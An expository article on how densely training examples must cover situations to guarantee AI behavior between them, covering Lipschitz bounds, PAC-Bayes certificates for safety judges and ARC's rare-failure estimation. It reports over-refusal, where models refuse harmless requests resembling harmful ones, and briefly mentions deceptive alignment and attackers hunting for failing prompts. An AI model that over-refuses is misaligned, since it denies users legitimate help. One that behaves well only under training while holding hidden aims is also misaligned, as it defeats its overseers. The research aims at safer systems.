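# How dense training examples must be to guarantee an AI system's behavior between them

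## When examples settle behavior between them, and when they do not

Developers of modern AI systems collect examples of situations paired with the right response, rather than writing a rule for every situation. A training procedure then adjusts the system until its responses match the examples. The examples are finite, but the situations the system will meet later are practically unlimited. Several branches of mathematics deal with this gap. Sampling theory covers how often to measure a signal to recover all of it, geometry covers how many points determine a shape, and learning theory covers how many labeled examples are needed to lower the error rate on new cases. For an AI system, the problem is how densely the training examples must cover the possible situations to guarantee its behavior in the rest.

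Suppose developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. In the training examples, it refuses to explain how to kill a neighbor's python and answers a question about how to stop a frozen program. A user then types "How to kill a python process", which to a programmer means shutting down a running program. This request shares most of its words with the refused example but its meaning with the answered one, so the chatbot should answer it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this prompt to illustrate over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them.

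Current models seldom refuse harmless requests in the prompt collections that researchers first built to study over-refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that the classic over-refusal collections left little room for improvement. The models still treated closely related requests differently. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topic. After rewriting, 263 of them no longer drew any refusal.

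### A line with five examples on it

The *situation space* is the set of all inputs the system might receive, together with a distance that measures how similar any two inputs are. The *target rule* is the behavior the trainers want for every input, though they know it only for the examples they label. The *trained network* is the function training produces, and it may differ from the target rule anywhere between examples.

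The word "function" needs some care here, because a language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 876 harmful prompts across 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the draw is). The model made conflicting decisions about whether to refuse on 32 percent of the prompts, or 27 percent when a different model judged the replies. It is safer to treat the network's output at a prompt as a probability of refusing than as a single decision.

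Text also has no single natural measure of distance. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, give the example of the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences of words differ. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) grades a request's neighbors by content. The nearest keep every entity, event and action and change only the wording, more distant ones drop one of these elements, and the most distant drop several. The two measures often give different results, because a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, and a single "not" can reverse it.

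*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts 300 requests on sensitive topics into five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. We can place the requests on one topic along a line from 0 to 1, with one training example in the middle of each level, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every point on the line is then within 0.1 of an example, so the five examples form a *δ-cover* with δ = 0.1. Four examples would be too few, because each covers a length of only 0.2. The smallest number of examples that covers the line, here five, is the *covering number*.

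Suppose the target rule assigns each situation a score, the system should refuse whenever the score is above zero, and the correct scores at the five examples are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The *margin* at an example is the distance of its score from zero, where the decision flips, so it is 0.6 for the example at 0.3 and 0.2 for the one at 0.5. The *decision boundary* is the set of situations at which the decision changes. If the score runs in a straight line through the examples, the boundary is the single point 0.6. With more coordinates, it becomes a surface. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the boundary that a cat-recognizing network draws through the space of all possible images, with the images it classes as cats on one side and all other images on the other.

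### Data without assumptions

The score doesn't have to be a straight line to fit the five examples. The polynomial g(x) = (x − 0.1)(x − 0.3)(x − 0.5)(x − 0.7)(x − 0.9) is zero at the five examples and nowhere else, so adding any nonzero multiple of it to the straight-line score gives a new score that still fits every example perfectly but differs from the line at every other point. With a multiple of 1,000, the score at 0.2 rises from −0.8 to 0.25, and the system now refuses a request that lies between two harmless examples. Larger multiples increase the difference without limit.

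The same construction works for any finite set of examples, however dense. Assuming that the score is "smooth" in the everyday sense does not rule it out, because polynomials have no jumps or kinks. A numerical limit is needed, such as a cap on how much the score can change per unit of distance.

When the number of possible situations is finite, we can count the rules that fit the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine sorting bowls of oatmeal into tasty and not tasty by three yes-or-no features: temperature, color and smell. After someone has tasted six of the eight possible bowls, four rules still fit the results, one for each way of labeling the last two. Any prediction for those two bowls is right about both under one rule, right about exactly one under two rules, and wrong about both under the fourth. Averaged over the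 four rules, every learning method therefore does as well as a coin toss. The same problem remains with more data. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible situations, and after a million of them have been labeled, 2^48,576 rules still fit.

The average treats every rule as equally likely, and critics have long objected that the real world is not like that. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, agrees that they give no reason to believe it is. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving further results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object more strongly that weighting all rules equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They still accept that any method that predicts unseen cases from data alone must favor some of the rules that fit the data over others. That preference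 is the method's *inductive bias*, and a guarantee about unseen cases is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the bias suits the target rule.

Cen and colleagues define a measure of this for language models. Two models in a class may give identical predictions on all the training prompts but disagree on other prompts. The *extrapolation uncertainty* of the class at δ is the largest such disagreement on any prompt within distance δ of the training data, on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap). If it is zero, models in the class that match on the training prompts also match on every prompt within that distance. If the class contains every conceivable model, it is 1 as soon as δ is large enough to include a single unseen prompt, because two models can agree on everything else and still put all their probability on different next words there. Only restricting the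 class of models reduces the uncertainty.

Even a value of zero shows only that all the models in the class that fit the data agree with one another. They could all agree on the wrong answer if the target rule is outside the class.

### One assumption about the target, another about the network

A guarantee therefore has to connect the network to the target rule. Let x be a new situation and e the nearest training example, at most δ away. If training succeeded, the network's score at e matches the target score, which anyone can check by running the network on e. Suppose that over a distance of δ the target score changes by at most a and the network's score by at most b. Then the two scores differ at x by at most a + b. If the margin at e is larger than both a and b, neither score can cross zero between e and x, so the network makes the right decision at x.

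Either assumption can fail while the other holds. On the five-example line, the target rule might make an exception for a narrow band of requests around 0.2, which the trainers would want refused. A network that has learned a straight line through the examples would grant those requests. Or the target rule might be the straight line while the network has learned the version with the polynomial added, so it refuses harmless requests around 0.2. In both cases, the training record contains correct responses to all five examples, just as it would if nothing were wrong.

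Real target rules do change this sharply. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) presents 57 cases in which one image is paired with two prompts that differ in exactly one word. The image and each prompt are harmless on their own, but one of the two combinations is unsafe. One word is the smallest difference two prompts can have when distance is counted in words, and a network that treats both combinations alike must get one of them wrong. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of requests that name the same event or institution, where one asks the model to explain and the other asks it to advocate. Adding pairs like these to the training data sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high. Extra examples therefore help when someone already knows where the target rule changes.

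The opposite failure is at least as well documented. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tested models on about 10,000 prompts, grouped into clusters that keep the intent fixed and vary the wording, so the right response is the same throughout a cluster. Models accepted one phrasing and rejected a close paraphrase. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a more extreme case in Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that scores text for safety from 0 to 1. Most rewordings of one polite refusal still had average scores of 0.96 or higher, but for some prompts, rewording the refusal changed the score by as much as 0.99.

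The two assumptions need different evidence. Inspecting the network can't show how quickly the right answer changes, because that depends on the subject of the task, such as medicine, law or ethics. How quickly the network's output changes depends on the particular network, and may be different after the next training run.

A network can also behave well where both assumptions fail, if its output changes abruptly exactly where the target rule's does. Models get some of the minimal pairs right, for example. In those cases, the correct behavior comes from the inductive bias or from other training data, and a nearby example does not guarantee it.

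### Between the examples and beyond them

The argument from x to e needs a nearby example, but much of the literature defines "between" differently. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new input as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains every example, and as extrapolation otherwise. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the sample exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. They conclude that deployed networks practically always extrapolate, and that extrapolation need not be a handicap, since many of these networks perform very well.

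The convex hull of the training examples is a poor guide to where behavior is guaranteed. If a million examples are spaced evenly around a circle, every new point on the circle falls outside their hull, because the hull's edges run straight from one example to the next, yet every new point is very close to an example. A point can also lie well inside the hull and far from every example, as Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) notes in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better than membership in the hull did. The experiments used small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, but the geometry does not depend on size. Freeborn, reviewing the dispute four years later, judges both sides probably right, because most predictions interpolate along a curved, lower-dimensional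 surface on which realistic inputs lie, but count as extrapolation by the hull test. Freeborn thinks networks probably do badly off that surface.

For a guarantee, a situation lies between the examples if at least one of them is within δ of it, and beyond them otherwise. Which of these holds depends on how distance is measured. Freeborn retells a 2018 demonstration by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a network was trained on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It succeeded on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 is between 6 and 8 on the number line, but every even number ends in 0 in binary, so 7 differs from all the examples in a digit that never varied among them.

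Alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims and limits its developers intend, constantly runs into this problem because its examples are few compared with the conversations and tasks the model later handles. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why* that developers "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario". They suspect that where examples are sparse, a model falls back on habits from its earlier training on general text. Hollander (2026), on The Foretellix CTO Blog, observes that makers of self-driving cars cannot enumerate every scenario either, and argues that this makes a systematic account of coverage more necessary.

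To judge whether a set of examples is dense enough, a developer first has to choose the guarantee, since a low failure rate on typical situations requires far less than correct behavior in every one. The developer then needs a limit on how fast behavior can change, or a restriction that serves the same purpose, such as a cap on the frequencies it contains or on how sharply the decision boundary bends. That limit and the margins determine the spacing δ. The spacing and the dimension of the situation space determine the number of examples, which may be far too large to be practical. If the number is practical, the developer has to check separately that the wanted behavior and the trained network stay within the limit. If either check fails or cannot be done, the developer has to decide where to put the examples that the budget allows and what the system may do in situations they do not cover.

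## Choosing the guarantee: a low failure rate or correct behavior everywhere

An *average guarantee* bounds how often the system fails on situations drawn from a stated distribution, such as the requests a chatbot receives in a month. A *uniform guarantee* holds in every situation, however rare, but it depends on limits to how fast behavior can change as the situation changes. An average guarantee needs no such limits, and a developer can get one by running tests.

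### What a run of clean tests proves

Guaranteeing a low failure rate through testing requires that the tester draw the test situations independently from a fixed distribution, and that the deployed system meet situations from that same distribution. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that the system fails on a single draw. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, this is at most e^(−3), just under 5 percent. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The rule also covers systems that choose their replies partly at random, as long as each test uses a fresh reply.

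Suppose a chatbot passes 30,000 tests. The bound on its failure rate is then 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce about 1,000 failures. Reducing the expected number of failures over those requests to one would take 30 million tests without a failure, and reducing the chance of any failure to 1 percent would take about 3 billion. If the chatbot had failed one of the original 30,000 tests, the bound would be about 4.7/30,000, or 1 in 6,300.

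The confidence level applies to the testing procedure. A system with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5 percent chance of passing, but if a developer tests twenty such systems, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 percent. Thousands of rewordings of a few hundred requests don't count as thousands of independent tests.

The tester also has to recognize failures. If the grader misses half of them, a clean record only shows that the rate of noticed failures is below 3/n, and the true rate may be twice as high. Thirty thousand conversations are a lot for people to grade, so developers increasingly use another language model as a judge, and then they need a guarantee on the judge's own error rate.

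### Certificates from the training examples

A developer with few labeled examples would rather use all of them for training, but the 3/n rule does not apply to examples that the network has trained on. A network that memorized its training data would pass a test on those examples and might fail everywhere else. The theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning accounts for this by including the number of rules that training could have chosen from. "Approximately" refers to the low failure rate and "probably" to the confidence level. A rule with a failure rate of p or more fits all n examples by luck with probability at most e^(−pn). If training chooses from M rules, the probability that at least one such rule fits is at most M times as large. Keeping that probability under 5 percent gives a bound of (ln M + 3)/n on the failure rate of a rule that fits every example.

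PAC-Bayes bounds let the developer favor some rules over others. Before seeing the data, the developer spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible rules, and a rule with more weight gets a tighter bound. If a rule that takes b bits to write down has weight 2^(−b), its bound is roughly (0.7b + 3)/n. An 80-bit rule that fits 30,000 examples perfectly therefore has a failure rate below about 1 in 500. For a network with billions of parameters, the same formula gives a bound far above 1, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

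Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid this problem by counting only the bits that training changes. They started from five existing judges in the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, which classify a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe, and froze the original weights. Their bound also allows for mistakes on the training examples. Their most compact method can store the adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter judge in 80 bits: a two-bit number for each of 32 layers and a 16-bit scale shared by all layers. With this method, they certified the following error rates at 95 percent confidence.

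| Benchmark | Labeled examples | Certified error rate, five judges | Error rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

On BeaverTails, the certified error rates are within two percentage points of the measured ones, so lowering them much would take a better judge, not better mathematics. LoRA, a standard way of adapting language models, produced judges with lower measured error rates on BeaverTails (14 to 15 percent), but its adaptations took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and the certified error rate was 100 percent for all of them.

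An ordinary test set often gives as good a bound as PAC-Bayes. On the two smallest benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues got a tighter bound by holding out about 10 percent of the examples for testing. On Aegis, about 1 percent was enough, and on BeaverTails the two kinds of bound differed by no more than three percentage points. PAC-Bayes helps most when labeled examples are too scarce to hold any out.

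These error rates also count missed dangers and false alarms equally. If 5 percent of replies are unsafe, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 5 percent, which is lower than any rate in the table. A developer mainly worried about missed dangers needs a separate bound on the error rate among unsafe replies.

The certificate holds for any training method, but it assumes that the labeled examples are independent draws from the distribution the judge will face and that the starting model was fixed without using them. It covers replies from one fixed generator, meaning the model or models that the judge supervises. A change to the generator's weights, sampling settings, system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or mix of user prompts voids the certificate, and the developer has to compute a new one from freshly labeled examples. Attacks alone do not void it. The certificate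 for Egida, which consists of attempts to trick models into unsafe replies, holds as long as later attacks come from the same distribution, but attackers have no reason to keep to that distribution.

### When a low failure rate is too weak

A guarantee about the average failure rate always permits some failures, so it is too weak when a single failure would be catastrophic. Billions of failure-free tests are rarely feasible, and some of the situations that matter most are too dangerous to test.

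A low failure rate is also a weak guarantee against an adversary. The rate weights each situation by how often it comes up, but an attacker looks for situations where the system fails and can use the same one repeatedly. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who draws prompts at random from the test distribution needs about 10,000 tries on average to find a failure. A script can easily make that many, and a guided search may need far fewer.

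The failure rate can rise without an attack or any change to the system. Suppose a system fails on every request of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 requests during testing. If its share grows to 1 in 100 after launch, 10 million uses bring 100,000 failures instead of 1,000. If no situation becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate rises at most k-fold. If deployment brings situations that the test distribution never contained, there is no such k, and the clean tests do not limit the failure rate.

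A uniform guarantee applies to each situation separately, so it holds for any mix of situations, whoever chooses the inputs. Comparing each new situation with its nearest example can give such a guarantee, but the developer has to justify limits on how fast both the target score and the network's score change between situations. The guarantee also applies only within the part of the situation space that the examples cover.

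### Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to improve on sampling without requiring correct behavior everywhere. It wants to estimate how often a network fails by analyzing its weights, rather than waiting for failures to appear in tests. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from ARC, gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^(−18), and testers would need around 10^18 random samples to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results.

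ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe a dangerous event so rare that ordinary training never samples it, so the network never learns to avoid it. The event may become much more likely once conditions change. Training against an estimate computed from the weights could make the event less likely even if it has never occurred. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that good estimates of this kind should reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model with unintended aims behaves well on every training input.

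Wu and colleagues' method works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The method starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and approximates the means and covariances of the first layer's outputs, along with some higher-order measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. It uses these statistics to approximate those of the second layer, and so on up to the network's output, without running any inputs through the network. For wide networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear functions and applies when the required error is small enough.

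The advantage was larger for rare events. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 percent, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event, and the 3/n rule would need about 1.7 million clean samples to bound the probability at that level. The method's estimates are accurate on average over random networks, but they are not upper bounds for a particular network, so the method could not replace a certificate even if it worked on the networks people use.

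The method does not yet work on trained networks. ARC explains that training can make some of the higher-order statistics the method leaves out much more important, and that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers.

ARC's results on trained networks are more modest. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, covers earlier experiments on trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) with one to four layers. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations worked better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. In 2025 ARC also reported partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained.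 As of November 2026, ARC's list of posts showed no extension of the 2026 method to fully trained networks. ARC and the platform AIcrowd also run a contest on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial case of finding the structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, whose distribution nobody can write down as a formula. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which is that if some of what happens inside a network can't and shouldn't be explained, it is unclear what the method has to explain and what it may leave out. An ARC researcher replied in 2026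 that the answers had become clearer and easier to prove wrong, though not necessarily more comforting.

ARC's executive director gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10 percent chance of success before broadly superhuman AI makes the group's work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the director defends the work as a backup, given a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods fail before AI reaches that level. That is a reasonable case for funding the research, but the research cannot yet give developers a guarantee.

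### Which guarantee to choose

For most uses of AI, an average guarantee is the sensible choice. A chatbot that wrongly refuses 1 in 10,000 harmless requests will refuse 1,000 out of 10 million, and most of those users can rephrase the request or look elsewhere. An average guarantee works for any network and any target rule, including rules that change abruptly. Developers can help keep its conditions true by drawing tests from live traffic and repeating them as the traffic changes. A failure-rate bound based on sound sampling is more useful than a uniform guarantee that depends on a false assumption about how smoothly the right answer varies.

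A developer can decide whether a low average failure rate is enough by multiplying the bound on that rate by the expected number of uses and the harm one failure could do. If the result is tolerable, and would stay tolerable if the riskiest requests became much more common, running more clean tests is probably more useful than trying to cover every situation. The calculation is unreliable when people gain from causing failures, because they will raise the rate on purpose.

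The right guarantee can differ between behaviors of the same system. A thousand wrong refusals would be a nuisance compared with the disaster of giving out working instructions for a biological weapon a thousand times, and people who want those instructions will search for a prompt that works. A developer could accept an average guarantee on harmless requests and seek a uniform one only for requests close to the dangerous ones. The uniform guarantee would only have to rule out answering when the system should refuse, since wrong refusals in that region do far less harm. It would also cover a smaller part of the situation space and so need fewer examples, although they may have to be very close together if small changes in a request can make it dangerous.

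## Computing the spacing from a limit on how fast behavior changes

A developer who wants correct behavior throughout some region, such as the requests close to dangerous ones, needs to know how far each example's guarantee extends, which depends on how fast the scores can change. A score's *Lipschitz constant*, L, is the most it can change per unit of distance, so its values for two situations a distance r apart differ by at most Lr. On the five-example line, the straight-line score rises by 0.4 over each gap of 0.2, so its constant is 2. Adding 1,000 times the polynomial makes the score climb from −1 to 0.25 between 0.1 and 0.2, which raises the constant to at least 12.5, so a cap of L = 3 rules that score out.

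### The distance within which a decision cannot flip

Suppose the network's score at an example e has margin γ. At a new situation x, a distance r from e, the score differs from the score at e by at most Lr. If r is less than γ/L, this difference is less than γ, so the score cannot reach zero between e and x, and the network makes the same decision at both. If every example has a margin of at least γ and the examples form a δ-cover of a region with δ below γ/L, every situation in that region gets the same decision as its nearest example.

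Proving a larger radius requires another assumption, because the score γ − L·d(x, e), where d is the distance, has Lipschitz constant L and margin γ at e, and it reaches zero at a distance of γ/L from e.

Only the ratio of γ to L matters. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both γ and L ten times larger, so the radius stays the same. To widen the radius, training has to raise the margins without making the score steeper, or flatten the score without reducing the margins. The argument also works for each example separately, using that example's margin and the steepest change in its neighborhood. Finding a trustworthy L for a large network is hard.

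### What the target rule has to satisfy

The theorem shows only that the network's decision stays the same near an example, so the target rule must meet a similar condition for that decision to stay right. If the target score has margin γ* at e and constant L*, the right decision cannot change within γ*/L* of e. A network that is right at e is therefore right at every situation closer to e than the smaller of γ/L and γ*/L*. The two scores can use different scales because only their signs have to agree.

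Often the trainers have no target score, only labels such as "refuse" and "answer". They can define a score as the distance from a situation to the nearest situation with the opposite right answer. Moving one unit changes that distance by at most one, so L* is 1, and the condition becomes that no situation within δ of an example has a different right answer from it. The trainers can't verify this from the labels alone. When distance counts changed words, meeting the condition is impractical for prompts where changing one word changes the right answer, because the trainers would have to label every such prompt individually.

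### The range that the examples leave open

Each example limits the score at x from above and below, and x has to satisfy all of these limits at once. Let the examples be e₁, e₂ and so on, with scores y₁, y₂ and so on. The tightest limits are

U(x) = the smallest value of yᵢ + L·d(x, eᵢ) over all examples,

W(x) = the largest value of yᵢ − L·d(x, eᵢ) over all examples.

These are the McShane–Whitney envelopes. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) explain in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* that every function that fits the examples and has a constant of at most L lies between W and U. Both envelopes meet these conditions, so no learning method can narrow the range without assuming more. The gap between them at x is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest example. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026)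 uses the midpoint of the two envelopes as its prediction. If the scores are exact, this prediction is wrong by at most half the gap.

On the five-example line with L = 3, the envelopes at 0.4 are −0.5 and −0.3. Both are negative, so the system answers the request under every consistent score. At 0.6 the envelopes are −0.1 and 0.1, so the system refuses under some consistent scores and answers under others. The examples and L determine the decision everywhere on the line except from about 0.567 to 0.633.

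Some situations always stay undecided if the situation space has no gaps. Along any continuous path from an example the system should answer to one it should refuse, the upper envelope U starts negative and ends positive, so it equals zero somewhere in between. At that point W is zero or less, because it never exceeds U, so the examples don't determine the decision. If the harmless and harmful situations form separate clusters with nothing realistic between them, the undecided band may contain no situation that matters.

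The width of the band depends on L and on the spacing. With L = 2, the true constant of the straight line, the band shrinks to the single point 0.6. With L = 6, more undecided stretches appear around 0.43 and 0.77, and together they take up more than a quarter of the line. A cautious overestimate of L therefore leaves more situations undecided, but the guarantee is void if L is set too low. If the examples form a δ-cover, they settle every situation whose true score is more than 2Lδ from zero. Halving the spacing halves that limit, but it stays above zero for any nonzero spacing.

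If a developer requires a margin of γ at every example, the scores of a refused example and an answered one differ by at least 2γ, so the two examples must be at least 2γ/L apart. A cover with δ below γ/L therefore cannot continue across the boundary. The developer has to leave a strip around the boundary out of the guaranteed region and decide separately what the system should do there.

Labeling mistakes can raise L, because the scores at any two examples set a lower limit on it. If the score at 0.3 on the line were recorded as 1 instead of −0.6, the rise from −1 at 0.1 would require L to be at least 10. Sanjuan and colleagues handle noisy data by fitting adjusted scores that stay close to the recorded ones while keeping L small. The envelopes then bound only functions that match the adjusted scores, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those scores are.

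### From the radius to the number of examples

Take γ = 0.5 and L = 4. The radius is 0.5/4 = 0.125, so each example covers a length of 0.25, and four examples, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, cover a line of length 1. (Strictly, the spacing must be slightly finer, because the score could just touch zero at a distance of exactly 0.125.)

With more coordinates, the examples are easiest to count if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. Each example then covers a cube with sides of 0.25, and these cubes fit together without gaps. Ten coordinates require 4^10 examples, about a million, and twenty require 4^20, about 10^12. Doubling L or halving the margin doubles the number of examples along each coordinate. With ten coordinates, that multiplies the total by 1,024, from about a million to about a billion.

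The constant and the spacing must use the same measure of distance. If L = 4 holds for ordinary straight-line distance instead, the corners of each cube are too far from its center for the guarantee to hold there. A square grid in ten dimensions then needs 13 examples per coordinate, or about 138 billion in all. These figures assume every combination of coordinates matters, but realistic inputs may vary in far fewer directions.

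### Why random examples have to outnumber planned ones

The count of 4^10 assumes that someone places each example at the center of its cube. But training examples usually come from users, websites or simulations, and can fall anywhere.

A random example can fall in one corner of a cube and be too far from the opposite corner. To be sure that any example in a cube covers all of it, the cubes must be half as wide. The unit line then has eight cells instead of four, and a ten-dimensional cube has 8^10, about 1.07 billion. Random draws also hit some cells repeatedly before they hit others for the first time. If there are K equally likely cells, N independent draws all miss a given cell with probability (1 − 1/K)^N, which is at most e^(−N/K). The chance that they miss at least one cell is at most K times that. Keeping it below η takes

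N ≥ K·ln(K/η).

For 95 percent confidence, η is 0.05. On the line, 41 random examples are enough, compared with four planned ones. In ten dimensions, the formula gives about 26 billion random examples, compared with about one million planned ones.

The formula overestimates the number of examples needed by less than it seems to. To cover a corner of the ten-dimensional cube, an example has to fall in the small cube with sides of 0.125 at that corner, which a random draw does about once in 1.07 billion tries. Covering just the cube's 1,024 corners with 95 percent confidence takes about 10.6 billion draws.

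Real data are also very unevenly spread. If the rarest cell has probability p, the formula becomes N ≥ ln(K/η)/p, so the rarest situations determine how many examples are needed. A uniform guarantee must cover rare requests too, but a developer who samples live traffic will see the common ones thousands of times before the first example of a rare one.

### Predicting only where the examples force an answer

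*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) uses the envelopes to decide when an image classifier should abstain. An encoder, a network that turns each image into 512 numbers, places similar images close together. A smaller network, called a head, then scores ten classes. Khosravani considers every head that respects a given Lipschitz constant and keeps a given margin at each labeled image. Labeled images of a class set a lower limit on how far that class is ahead of its rivals at a new image, and labeled images of other classes set an upper limit. If the upper limit for a class is negative, no such head can choose it. The method predicts a class when it is the only one left, or when its lower limit exceeds every other class's upper limit. Otherwise it abstains.

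The experiments used the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, which show animals and vehicles, and the 26,032 test images of SVHN, which show house numbers. The limit on labels ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent of each collection, which is 50 to 500 labels for CIFAR-10. Khosravani compared three ways of choosing which images to label. Greedy selection picks the image with the most neighbors that no chosen image covers yet. Farthest-first selection picks the image farthest from those already chosen. Random selection picks images at random. The table gives the largest share of each collection for which the method made a prediction.

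| Images | Choice of labels | 0.5% labeled | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Greedy | 80.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 51.5% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Farthest-first | 13.9% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | Greedy | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| SVHN | Random | 68.2% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| SVHN | Farthest-first | 33.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

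Fifty labels settled four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 photographs, in a space with 512 coordinates where a grid would need far too many examples. Much of this is due to the encoder, which had already trained on the collections' separate training images and presumably gathers most images of a class into a tight cluster that one label can cover. Farthest-first selection, a standard way of shrinking the largest distance to an example, did worst in every column, probably because it picks unusual images with few neighbors. With so few labels, covering the crowded parts of the space settles more images than trying to cover all of it.

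More labels sometimes reduced coverage. On SVHN, coverage under greedy selection fell from 77.9 to 60.8 percent as the number of labels increased tenfold. This can happen because Khosravani trains a new head for each set of labels, which changes the margins and the constant L. If L and the scores were fixed, coverage could not fall, because each new example can only narrow the envelopes.

Khosravani states that the method certifies only agreement between heads, and that correctness requires further assumptions, such as a clear separation between the classes in the encoder's space. This is the same condition on the target rule as before. If the encoder places a truck in the middle of the cars, every consistent head will classify it as a car, and the method will predict "car" instead of abstaining.

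### A wall that the certificate misses

The same reasoning can certify a *world model*, which predicts the result of each action so that a planner can choose between them. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied world models written as short programs. A program passed the acceptance test if its predictions matched the real system on 40 random runs of 80 steps each. One system was a simulated cart on a track with a wall. A situation in this system has three coordinates: position, velocity and the push the planner applies.

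Suppose the true system and the program both have a constant of at most L, and the program is accurate to within ε at every tested step. If every situation in a region lies within ρ of a tested step, the program's error in the region is at most ε + 2Lρ. The factor is 2 because the true behavior and the prediction can change in opposite directions. An error of size η at one point must still exceed ε everywhere within (η − ε)/(2L) of that point, so a large error can be confined to a tiny region only if the true system or the program changes very steeply there.

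The runs were random, so Aguilar Martín had to bound the chance of a gap in the cover. The steps within a run depend on each other, and 80 of them are equivalent to only about six independent steps, so the bound treats each whole run as a single draw. The certificate divides the region into 36 cells, and a run misses the hardest cell with probability at most 0.814. The chance that 40 runs leave any cell empty is then at most 36 × 0.814^40, or about 1 percent. The resulting radius is ρ = 0.363. If L is 1.27, the cart's own constant away from the wall, and the tolerance is 0.01, the error in the region is at most about 0.93. An error of 4.2, the size of the mistake a program makes at the wall if it leaves the wall out, cannot occur in the region if L is 5.77 or less.

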